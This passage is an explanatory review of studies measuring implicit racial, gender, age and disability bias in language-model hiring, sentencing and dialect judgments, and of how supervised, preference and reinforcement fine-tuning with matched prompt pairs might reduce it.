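# Preference and reinforcement fine-tuning to reduce implicit bias in language-model decisions

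## Implicit bias, indirect decisions and the training methods

A language model has implicit bias if it treats people unequally when a prompt only hints at a social group or raises the subject indirectly, even though it rejects the matching stereotype when asked about it directly. Developers try to reduce this bias in post-training, which covers everything they do to a model after the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. The model before post-training is called the base model.

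In a matched pair, two prompts, called arms, might contain the same job application, with the same degree, experience and cover letter, but name the applicant Emily in one and Lakisha in the other. Both include the question of whether the employer should interview the applicant. The name is an implicit cue, a detail that suggests a group without stating it. The question is an indirect decision task because it calls for a choice about a person without mentioning race. A model that treats the arms equally gives "Yes" the same probability in both. The same model may well reject the claim that Black applicants make worse employees, but rejecting it doesn't ensure that the two probabilities are equal.

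### Asking about groups and deciding about people

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 showed little bias on the standard benchmarks. On ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped guess, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. So they built two less direct tests, which the journal version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), calls the Word Association Test and the Relative Decision Test.

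The word test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The model receives two labels, say Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and must write one label after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus one. It runs from −1 to 1, with zero for no association. In the decision test, which uses the same material, the model writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then assigns one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. A stereotyped assignment counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so even treatment averages 0.5.

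Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models, three Llama 2 chat models and Alpaca-7B. The 21 stereotypes covered race, gender, religion and health. Both tests found bias in 19 of the 21, with t statistics of 76.39 for associations and 36.25 for decisions. These values are so large mainly because the study used 33,600 prompts. Dividing each by the square root of its sample size gives an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations for associations and 0.22 for decisions. If each decision score is a single 0 or 1, the decision effect means that roughly 61 in 100 assignments were stereotyped, compared with 50 under even treatment.

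Results varied widely around that average. The effects were strongest for race, and among the race decisions, they were strongest in hiring. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job and the White candidate for the executive's. The models showed no negative association with Asian or Hispanic names in the word test, and they favored gay candidates. Larger models had stronger word associations, but decision bias did not correlate with model size.

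The main estimate of how well association predicts decisions comes from GPT-4. Each one-point rise in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68 (a logistic coefficient of 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.753 to 1.219). A further check on Llama3-Chat-8B also found that word pairings predicted decisions better than the model's internal representations of the words did. The relationship is real, but the study's design makes it look stronger than it is. GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so it had already produced its word pairings when it made the decision. As Bai and colleagues warn, the decision tasks were also tailored to the associations. For example, a model that has just matched Julia with "wedding" then allocates a wedding workshop. The coefficient should not be applied to loan applications, which have no such overlap with the word pairings.

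GPT-4 showed less bias when it saw one profile and answered Yes or No, but it was still less willing to give a member of the favored group the worse role (a mean yes-to-no ratio of 0.59, against 0.85 to 0.97 for the other combinations). Matched pairs like Emily and Lakisha also present one person at a time, so they will probably show smaller gaps than a test that makes two people compete. Many of the prompts in this study also state the group explicitly ("Black", "White"), while others give only a person's name.

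Dialect is a cleaner hidden cue. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked each model what sort of person would say this, then compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" after each version. They tested twelve model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and pooled the results with those from a set of tweets whose meanings did not match.

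The models linked the African American English versions with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where the tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose a sentence of death rather than life in prison for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The trials were deliberately artificial, because real evidence would have made the effect of dialect harder to isolate.

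Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the adjectives that the models associated with Black people on a favorability scale from −2 to 2. When the prompts named Black people explicitly, favorability rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompts used African American English instead, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within noise. They write in the abstract that preference training "exacerbates" the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes, but the discrepancy grew only because the overt stereotypes became more favorable while the covert ones barely changed. The comparison covers two commercial models and nine prompts per condition, which is weak evidence for a general claim about human feedback.

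In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) found a wider split by having models act as people. They crossed gender, race and political ideology with four scenarios (fleeing a possible flood, joining a protest against official advice, sharing a negative article about a candidate, and training as an astronaut or a plumber) for 12 test cases. For every group in each case, the model wrote 100 personas, then decided as each one. In the direct version, the model was told what somebody had decided and picked the group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" among the options. The demographic parity difference is the highest decision rate among the groups minus the lowest, so zero means all groups had the same decision rate.

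| Model | Asked directly: mean difference (significant cases of 12) | Acting as the person: mean difference (significant cases of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.808 (12) | 0.069 (2) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.741 (9) | 0.549 (10) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.000 (0) | 0.513 (9) |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 (1) | 0.549 (11) |

These numbers are limited evidence of implicit bias, because the persona prompt states the group openly and the model plays the person instead of judging them. When Li and colleagues removed the persona text and left only a name and a group label, GPT-4o's gender and race differences in the flood scenario vanished. GPT-3 scored low partly because its agents mostly gave the same answer whatever persona they were assigned, so some of the apparent rise in bias comes from models following the prompt better. In the six comparisons where earlier research on real people supported a prediction, GPT-4o's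 differences ran in the same direction. The researchers leave open whether a simulation should erase such differences. Despite these limits, the results show that a model's score on direct questions was a very poor guide to its behavior.

### Later models

Newer models show the same bias less consistently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reran the word test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Without reasoning (intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers), GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 had average bias scores between 0.41 and 0.59. With reasoning, Claude's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while Gemini's and Llama's barely changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130 against 0.413 for GPT-4.1, though these are different models. Reasoning did not similarly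 reduce associations for neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones (such as "cause", which often appears near "damage"). This fits the idea that reasoning lets some models recognize and avoid stereotypes without changing their underlying associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the word test to another group and found that models showed no bias when asked explicitly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender".

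*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares models' bias in question answering when a person's group is stated and when it is only hinted at. The three proprietary models tested had near-zero bias scores. When the context did not settle the answer, all eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were more biased with the hint than with the stated group, by a median of 0.25.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives about tenants, neighbors and roommates. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard for tenants but worse as the relationship grew closer, which suggests that prestige matters separately from race. They measured word probabilities, not housing decisions.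 A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, using the same tweets as Hofmann's group. The gap between dialects grew when both versions appeared in one prompt, much as Bai's group found for paired candidates, although variants of Llama did not show this consistently. The gap grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present that as contrary to Hofmann's result, but their prompts labelled a text as African American English, whereas Hofmann's asked about Black people. A model could easily have learned to speak well of a racial group and still rate a labelled dialect badly.

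### What "implicit" refers to

Part of the disagreement among these studies comes from different uses of the word "implicit". *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), describes implicit bias as a "subtle, unconscious, and automatic" tendency in the model, by analogy with human psychology. Bai and colleagues use the term for an indirect way of measuring associations and disclaim any view about conscious or unconscious states. Hofmann and colleagues apply "implicit" to the text, because the prompt never states the speaker's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title, which contrasts "Implicit Linguistic Signals" with "Explicit User Profiles".

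These uses of "implicit" can apply to different prompts. A prompt about a Black and a White preschooler names the groups and tests for a hidden association with them, while a tweet in dialect leaves the group unstated, whether or not the model has a hidden association with it. Training that fixes one problem may not fix the other, and using one word for both would hide that difference. From here on, "implicit" describes a cue in the prompt, such as a name, dialect, club or language, that suggests a group without stating it. A group named in the prompt is a "stated attribute", and a learned link between a group and a trait is an "association". This usage does not assume that a model has an unconscious. It is also practical, because anyone can check a prompt for a cue, whereas an association has to be inferred from the model's behavior or internals.

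### The training methods

Human feedback left dialect prejudice unchanged, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The methods below differ in how they use examples to change a model, but each needs data or scoring that captures a difference between the arms being compared.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give, making those responses more probable. For a matched pair, the obvious approach is to use the same response for both prompts. Kondapally and colleagues did nearly this, training models to give both versions of a tweet the score the standard version received. The training narrowed the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the gains did not hold consistently when it compared them side by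 side.

Preference pairs carry a weaker kind of information. Each consists of one prompt and two responses, and a person or another model marks the better response, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. Unfair treatment can be hard to spot because an annotator normally sees only one version of the prompt. Rejecting Lakisha may look defensible to an annotator who doesn't know that the same application succeeded under Emily's name, and an ordinary preference pair doesn't include that information.

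A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give higher numerical scores to the kind of response that annotators preferred. It can then score responses that no annotator saw. It can also learn the annotators' own reactions to a name or a dialect and pass them on to every model trained against it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find odd responses that score well but read badly. But the penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference model's existing habits, which may include unequal treatment.

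Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset rather than fresh responses from the policy, so it needs less computation but depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains.

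Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The policy answers the prompt several times, a reward model or a simple program scores the answers, and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. If every sampled answer to the Lakisha prompt is "No", all of them score the same and the policy learns nothing from them, however unfair the answer. Because the comparison stays within one prompt, a reward for equal treatment also has to use answers to the Emily prompt, which must be sampled separately.

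## What ordinary post-training does to decisions about people

Anyone who wants to train a model to treat people more equally first needs to know how unequally it treats them now, and how much of that came from post-training with other aims. The most direct way to find out is to give the same decisions to a base model and to the post-trained model built from it. Two research teams did this for hiring in 2026. One stated each candidate's demographic group, while the other only hinted at it. The teams reached different conclusions about how consistently post-training changes the treatment of race.

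### Hiring when the résumé states the group

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates with known education, experience, grades and skills. They wrote every résumé in eight versions, one for each combination of gender, race (Black or White) and disability status, and stated all three in a block near the top. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between the résumés of two different candidates, by answering "1" or "2".

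The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as in group, so the researchers separated the influences with a logistic regression:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β_d Δd + δ·ΔX + λ·Δp

Here Δd is the difference between candidates i and j on one demographic attribute, ΔX represents their differences in qualifications, and Δp represents the difference in their order of appearance. The coefficient β_d, which Wang and colleagues call the log discrimination ratio, is the amount that belonging to the group adds to the log odds of selection when everything else is equal, so a value of zero means equal treatment.

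For the post-trained models, the ratios were +0.119 for female candidates, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Between otherwise identical candidates, a woman would beat a man about 53 times in 100, a Black candidate would beat a White one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate would beat a non-disabled one about 48 times. Every post-trained model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. The disability effect was positive in some models and negative in others, so its average describes the group of models better than it describes any one of them.

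Ten of the post-trained models could be compared with their base versions. In these pairs, post-training increased the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. The percentages are large mainly because the base effects were tiny. The last two columns below show each effect divided by the weight the same models gave to one year of work experience.

| Group | Base models: log ratio | Post-trained: log ratio | Base models: years of experience | Post-trained: years of experience |
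|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

Measured this way, the advantages grew only slightly and the disability penalty shrank, because post-training also raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. A logistic coefficient measures a factor's influence relative to the randomness in the choices. The base models chose almost at random, and the regression explained essentially none of their decisions. Training that makes a model's choices less random will therefore enlarge the coefficient on every factor that already had a small influence. The disability penalty also shrinks when it is measured against education, grades or skills instead of experience.

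Both scales are legitimate. Applicants care about their chance of selection, and the gaps in that chance did widen. But the 413% figure is poor evidence that developers taught models a new preference for Black candidates, because most of the increase would have followed from any training that made the choices less random. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of supervised examples from those of preference training or reinforcement learning.

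The gaps also depended on the résumé. Résumés without work experience also lacked the descriptions that revealed general skills. For these résumés, the post-trained models' disability penalty grew from −0.072 to −0.121, and the female advantage fell from 0.136 to 0.096. A developer who builds matched pairs only from résumés with work experience would therefore underestimate the disability gap among applicants for a first job.

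### Hiring when names and dates are the only cues

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used implicit cues, with names such as Tanisha Chatman and Jacob Schultz to suggest race and gender, and a graduation year to suggest whether the applicant was under 35 or over 45. They had the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight model families choose between two short profiles for a vacancy. One profile stayed the same, and the other had each of the eight combinations of cues in turn. They ran each combination 20 times, reversing the order of the profiles in half the runs.

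On average, post-training raised the selection rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black-sounding names and 1.1 points for female names, and lowered it by 3.6 points for older applicants. The average race shift disappears without two model families, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions selected Black-named candidates 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White-named ones, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. Eight of the ten post-trained models had a race effect of about one point or less. Gender effects in the post-trained models ranged from zero to roughly 10 points. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 3, where it had been 3.3 points before post-training.

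The two groups' averages are closer than the headline percentages suggest. Wang and colleagues found a shift of 0.077 for Black candidates and 0.101 for women, which near an even choice correspond to about 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. Both effects are smaller when one candidate is clearly stronger. After post-training, the average female advantage is about three points in both studies. The studies disagree mainly about race. Wang's group found an advantage for Black candidates in nearly every post-trained model, while Bone's group found very little in most of theirs.

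The form of the cue is the most likely explanation. A block listing gender, race and disability looks like an equal-opportunity form, and it may trigger whatever a model has learned about discrimination when a surname does not. *ImplicitBBQ* also found that models respond differently to stated and hinted groups, although it tested question answering. But the studies also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues included proprietary systems and models from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, while Bone's group used only open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion. Wang's candidates had full résumés, and Bone's had a few lines each. Repeating Wang's experiment with names in place of the demographic block would directly test whether the form of the cue matters.

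Bone and colleagues found that post-training changed the treatment of age most consistently. It moved eight of the ten families against older applicants, with a median shift of −4.7 points among those eight. They traced the change through Olmo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from each stage of training. The age penalty was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 9.4 after DPO and 9.3 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest rise in the weight on skills and job history, and it removed a two-point advantage for Black names.

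In Olmo, preference training did not create the age penalty and did little to reduce it. This is only one model, and its final stage rewarded answers that a program can check, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general (bias can also grow under plain GRPO). Developers should still measure the gap after each stage, because a DPO run that starts from the supervised checkpoint inherits a penalty twice as large as the base model's, and the reference model then keeps the policy close to that level.

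Small gaps can matter more when many employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. The rate rose from 5.6% for base models to 17.3% for post-trained ones, mainly because the post-trained models agreed more about qualifications, which isn't necessarily unfair. But exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with otherwise identical profiles, so that difference comes from the age cue.

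### The reversal of the callback gap

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) examined how models have changed over the years, which neither group's main comparison does. Its audit of 14 models followed the design of field experiments in which economists send employers matched applications under different names. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, and it answered yes or no to a phone screen, known as a callback. The audit used 24,024 matched pairs for about 6,000 real job postings, with distinctively Black and White names to signal race.

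GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women. The largest gap in favor of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

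The old and new gaps differ more than percentage points suggest. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. In log odds, its race gap is about 0.26 in favor of White names. The largest reversal, in Llama 3.1 8B, is about 0.12 in favor of Black names. That model accepted 42% of applicants, and a percentage-point gap near that rate converts to a smaller log-odds gap than it would near 91%.

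Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. Their audit can't establish this, since it includes only one model from 2023 and no base models, and pretraining data, model size and architecture also changed between releases. The direction of the bias also varies between tests. In *FAIRE* (2025), a résumé-scoring study, Llama 3.3 70B scored résumés with Black cues 0.35 points lower than the originals, whereas Gao and colleagues found no significant race gap in the same model. Llama also scored the versions for every other racial group below the originals, so some of the penalty may come from the edits themselves.

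The history from GPT-3.5-turbo onward looks like overcorrection, a change that removes one group's disadvantage by creating one for another. The base-model comparisons are more mixed. Wang's base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so post-training enlarged an existing advantage. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 began with a clear disadvantage for Black names and ended near zero, which is an ordinary correction. A developer can tell these cases apart only by measuring both the size and the sign of the gap before and after training. A fairness score that records only the size would show no change in a model that moved from +2 to −2.

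An average gap near zero can also hide frequent unequal treatment. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, yet its answer changed with the name in 2,803 pairs (11.7%). These changes nearly canceled out, with 1,382 favoring the White name and 1,421 the Black name. Gemma 4 31B had a significant gap of 0.67 points but changed its answer in only 2.3% of pairs. Some of these changes probably reflect sensitivity to any new name, whatever group it suggests. They still violate counterfactual invariance, the requirement that an irrelevant cue not change the decision, and training that targets only the average gap would not remove them.

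### Disability in the training data

To investigate why post-training helped women and Black candidates but hurt disabled ones, Wang and colleagues examined the data used to train Olmo 3, the only family in their study with fully open training data. They had a language model classify the 110,295 safety examples in its supervised fine-tuning set. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The differences widened in examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability had 22% less coverage than gender and 33% less than race. In examples that argued for a group's equality, disability had 34% less coverage than gender and 40% less than race.

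The researchers also changed one label in a prompt, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured at each layer how far the change pushed the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer, post-training had shifted this push by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

The data explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With three groups and one training set, almost any property on which disability ranks last would fit equally well. The internal measurement adds little, because a push towards answering "1" in the final layer is so close to the answer itself that it mostly restates the behavior to be explained. Wang and colleagues mention a different possibility. Under norms about race and gender, employers are expected to ignore the attribute, while under disability law they are also expected to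 make accommodations, so a model may learn to treat disability as relevant to the job. The two explanations suggest different remedies. More examples about disability would address a shortage in the data, but if they mostly discuss accommodations, they could strengthen the link between disability and cost. Retraining Olmo with more disability examples would be a much better test than counting the existing ones.

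### Models that fail to represent race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose an explanation for a different failure, in which post-training reduces overt bias but increases hidden associations. They gave Llama 3 70B a two-word version of Bai's word test, in which the model matches the labels "black" and "white" to a pair of words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word half the time. The base model made that link in 64.1% of cases and the post-trained model in 91.4%. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they agreed with such associations, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% after post-training.

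The word task doesn't specify whether "black" means a race or a color. To see which meaning the models used, Sun and colleagues applied activation patching to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the model's activations for "black" and "white" during the word task and inserted them into a separate prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt described the words as colors (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, so both meanings were about equally present. The researchers infer that post-trained models have learned to suppress racial stereotypes, but only when they represent the subject as race.

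They tested this by making the model represent race more strongly. First, they took activations from a prompt in which "black" and "white" clearly meant races and inserted them during the word task. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and inserting the activations in early layers worked best. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that paired ambiguous uses of the two words with statements about race. For this they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Biased pairings fell to 42.3% when they adapted the first 20 layers and to 58.7% when they adapted only the later ones.

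Fine-tuning the early layers also cut biased answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias, from 46.5% to 26.4%. But the model also became more likely to make a positive remark about race without ever answering the question, and a lender or employer could not use a model that did this often. The rate rose from 0.7% of responses before training to 3.7% after training the early layers and about 17% after training the later layers or all of them.

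The experiments show that representing race can change the output. They are less convincing evidence of bias against people. Telling the model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colors barely changed its pairings, so the 91.4% may partly reflect the colors' ordinary symbolism. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a defensible standard for harm, but it doesn't identify the cause. They also didn't test any hiring or lending decisions.

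The results were very different with names such as DeShawn and Jake. The post-trained 8B model did represent race, and the patching score fell to −0.345. The 70B model linked the Black names with negative words in only 38.5% of cases, below the even-handed 50%. Some of that shortfall could come from answers that avoided the pairing, since the measure counts everything except a biased pairing as unbiased. Any remaining shortfall would be consistent with the advantage for Black names in Gao's audit. In that case, race blindness is a poor explanation for name-based hiring gaps, and recognizing race doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

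A model trained to give equal probabilities of "Yes" for Emily and Lakisha could stop registering that the names suggest different races, or it could register the difference and give it no weight. Both solutions produce the same probabilities on the training pairs, but they may lead to different behavior elsewhere. If the model stops connecting Lakisha with race, it may still connect the name with other things it absorbed from text, such as poverty or a lack of qualifications, and it may no longer apply what it learned about racial discrimination. The color results from Sun and colleagues make this a reasonable concern, though nobody has shown it for names by this method. Deleting the directions in a model's activations that carry demographic information would run the same risk, since it is nearly the reverse of what Sun and colleagues did.

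A developer doesn't need to know how the model works inside to check whether training on hiring pairs changed only its hiring decisions. After training, the developer can use the same names in a word-association test and in decisions that the training didn't cover. If the hiring gap has closed but the model still associates the names with negative words, that association could still affect other decisions.

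## Building the training tasks and measuring the gap

Training a model to treat applicants equally requires many matched pairs of applications, plus others held out to check the result. Mistakes in building the pairs are hard to spot later. For instance, if the two applications in a pair differ in something the job requires, training on them will teach the model to ignore a real qualification.

### Building a pair step by step

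The first step is to write the scenarios. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) built a set of decision questions, now known as DiscrimEval, for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model suggest 96 kinds of decision, such as approving a mortgage or granting parole, and write a template for each with blanks for age, race and gender. They kept 70, removing templates about children and any in which "Yes" was not clearly good for the person. A "Yes" to closing someone's bank account is bad for that person, so averaging it with loan approvals could make a model that consistently disfavors a group look fair.

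The developer then writes the qualifications before adding any demographic detail, because a language model that writes Emily's and Lakisha's résumés from scratch may give them different achievements. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, keeps these stages separate. The candidate should usually be a borderline case, since an outstanding one may get a "Yes" in both versions even if the model is biased. DiscrimEval's templates therefore lean towards "Yes" but mention some drawbacks. Yashwant and colleagues also include candidates who don't suit the job. In training, such candidates would help stop a model from closing the gap by approving everyone.

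The next step is to add the cue, which should be the only difference between the arms. Swapping one name for another in a fixed text guarantees this. For DiscrimEval, a language model rewrites each template to include the name, which can introduce other small changes in wording.

Each group also needs several names. If Lakisha is the only name used for Black applicants, the result may be specific to that name. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, rotates 36 first names and draws surnames from a separate list. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tests 216 versions of a startup founder's profile 25 times each but uses only three names for each combination of gender and origin. The repeated runs reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't show whether a fourth name would get the same treatment.

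The prompt ends with a question and a fixed set of answers. DiscrimEval's prompts include the start of the model's reply and stop where the next word should be "yes" or "no", and the researchers record the probability of each. Together, the two words had more than 99% of the probability on average, so ignoring other replies loses very little.

Finally, the developer divides the cases into training and test sets, keeping every variant of a case in the same set. The version of DiscrimEval that states each person's group has 9,450 questions, but they come from only 70 templates with 135 variants each. If the developer assigned questions at random, every template would almost certainly end up in both sets. The model could then do well on the test by remembering the answer it had learned for the same mortgage application with a different applicant. Assigning whole templates to one set or the other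 avoids this. A test set made from a fifth of the templates has 1,890 questions but only 14 separate cases. To measure how the model treats unfamiliar names, the developer also needs to keep some names out of the training set.

### What a name suggests besides race

Names like Emily and Lakisha suggest more than race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) explains that a name also carries information about social status, region and when a family immigrated. Within a racial group, people see names common among highly educated mothers as less strongly tied to race. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) reports that people rate Hispanic names as markedly more foreign and modestly more working-class than White ones. Names also hint at age because they go in and out of fashion. To generate names for an audit of hiring models in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) asked for ones common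 among people born between 1970 and 2000.

Models differ in the social status they infer from the same names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) had four models rate the race and social status that each name suggested. All four identified the intended race every time, but one rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen rated none of the Black names that way. Replacing Emily with Lakisha may therefore change both perceived race and perceived status for one model, but only perceived race for another.

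This mixture of race and class does little harm in training, because a name is irrelevant to the job whatever it suggests, but it limits what a developer can conclude from the gap. A lower probability for Lakisha shows that the name matters, but the cause could be race, class or both. To separate them, a developer would need pairs of names that suggest different races but a similar class, and would need to check that the model under test makes those associations.

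### Résumés without names

Some employers try to avoid bias by deleting names from résumés before screening. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the cues to ethnicity and gender that remain, using jobs in Singapore. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each of 100 real job descriptions, none of which required a particular language or ethnicity. They then made versions of each résumé by adding a final section that listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Chinese man might list Mandarin, the robotics club and building computers, while a Malay woman might list Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. Each job had 41 résumés: the original and five versions for each of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender.

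The models could easily identify the groups. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the list of languages alone, while it relied on activities, volunteering and hobbies to identify gender.

Eighteen models then compared each version with the original, which had no final section. In gender-balanced occupations, résumés with Chinese cues won 64.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The rates were 60.8% for White cues, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. Every group beat the original, so the extra section itself probably explains much of the rise above 50%. The spread of about seven points between groups is the better measure of unequal treatment. When the models scored résumés one at a time, Chinese men had the best average rank and Malay women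 the worst. Men also ranked above women within all four ethnic groups.

Some of these cues could be relevant to the job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on four models, using résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often in all four, and the spread between groups ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini. They conclude that job relevance probably isn't the whole explanation, but their evidence doesn't rule that out, because Mandarin could help in many Singapore jobs that don't require it. GPT-5 mini chose even the least favored language version over a résumé that listed no languages about 76% of the time, which suggests that it treated languages as a skill. Before training on such pairs, a developer has to decide whether the model should ignore Mandarin.

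Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, avoided that difficulty by listing English as the only language on every résumé. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, or 620 in total. One version had no cues. The other 30 covered five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) at three levels of salience (how obvious the cue was), with two wordings for each combination. The cues appeared only in descriptions of community work, activities and interests.

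Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the subtlest cues. A test with only obvious cues would have missed these large differences between models. Deleting the names and languages does not remove the signal of a person's background. An employer could delete the whole section, but would lose any relevant experience in it.

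Recognizing an applicant's background barely affected the scores in the Sydney study. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This may conflict less with the Singapore results than it appears to. In Singapore, a résumé succeeded in the scoring test only if it tied for the highest score for its job, so one point could decide the outcome. Tan's group also combined several stereotyped details in each résumé and included large proprietary models that Chen and Xiao did not test.

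### Choosing what to reward

Once the pairs are built, the developer must decide which answers training should encourage. A merit label rewards the correct decision about each applicant. A target of equal probabilities requires P(Yes) to be the same in both arms. A target of equal selection rates requires the same share of each group to be selected. US employment guidelines contain a looser version of this last target, the four-fifths rule, which treats a procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's.

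These targets can conflict. Suppose ten people from group A apply for a job, six of them qualified, and ten from group B apply, four of them qualified.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 20 | Equal treatment of identical résumés | Selected from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who is qualified | 20 | Yes | 6 and 4 |
| Select the best five in each group | 18 | No | 5 and 5 |
| Toss a coin for each applicant | 10 on average | Yes | 5 and 5 on average |

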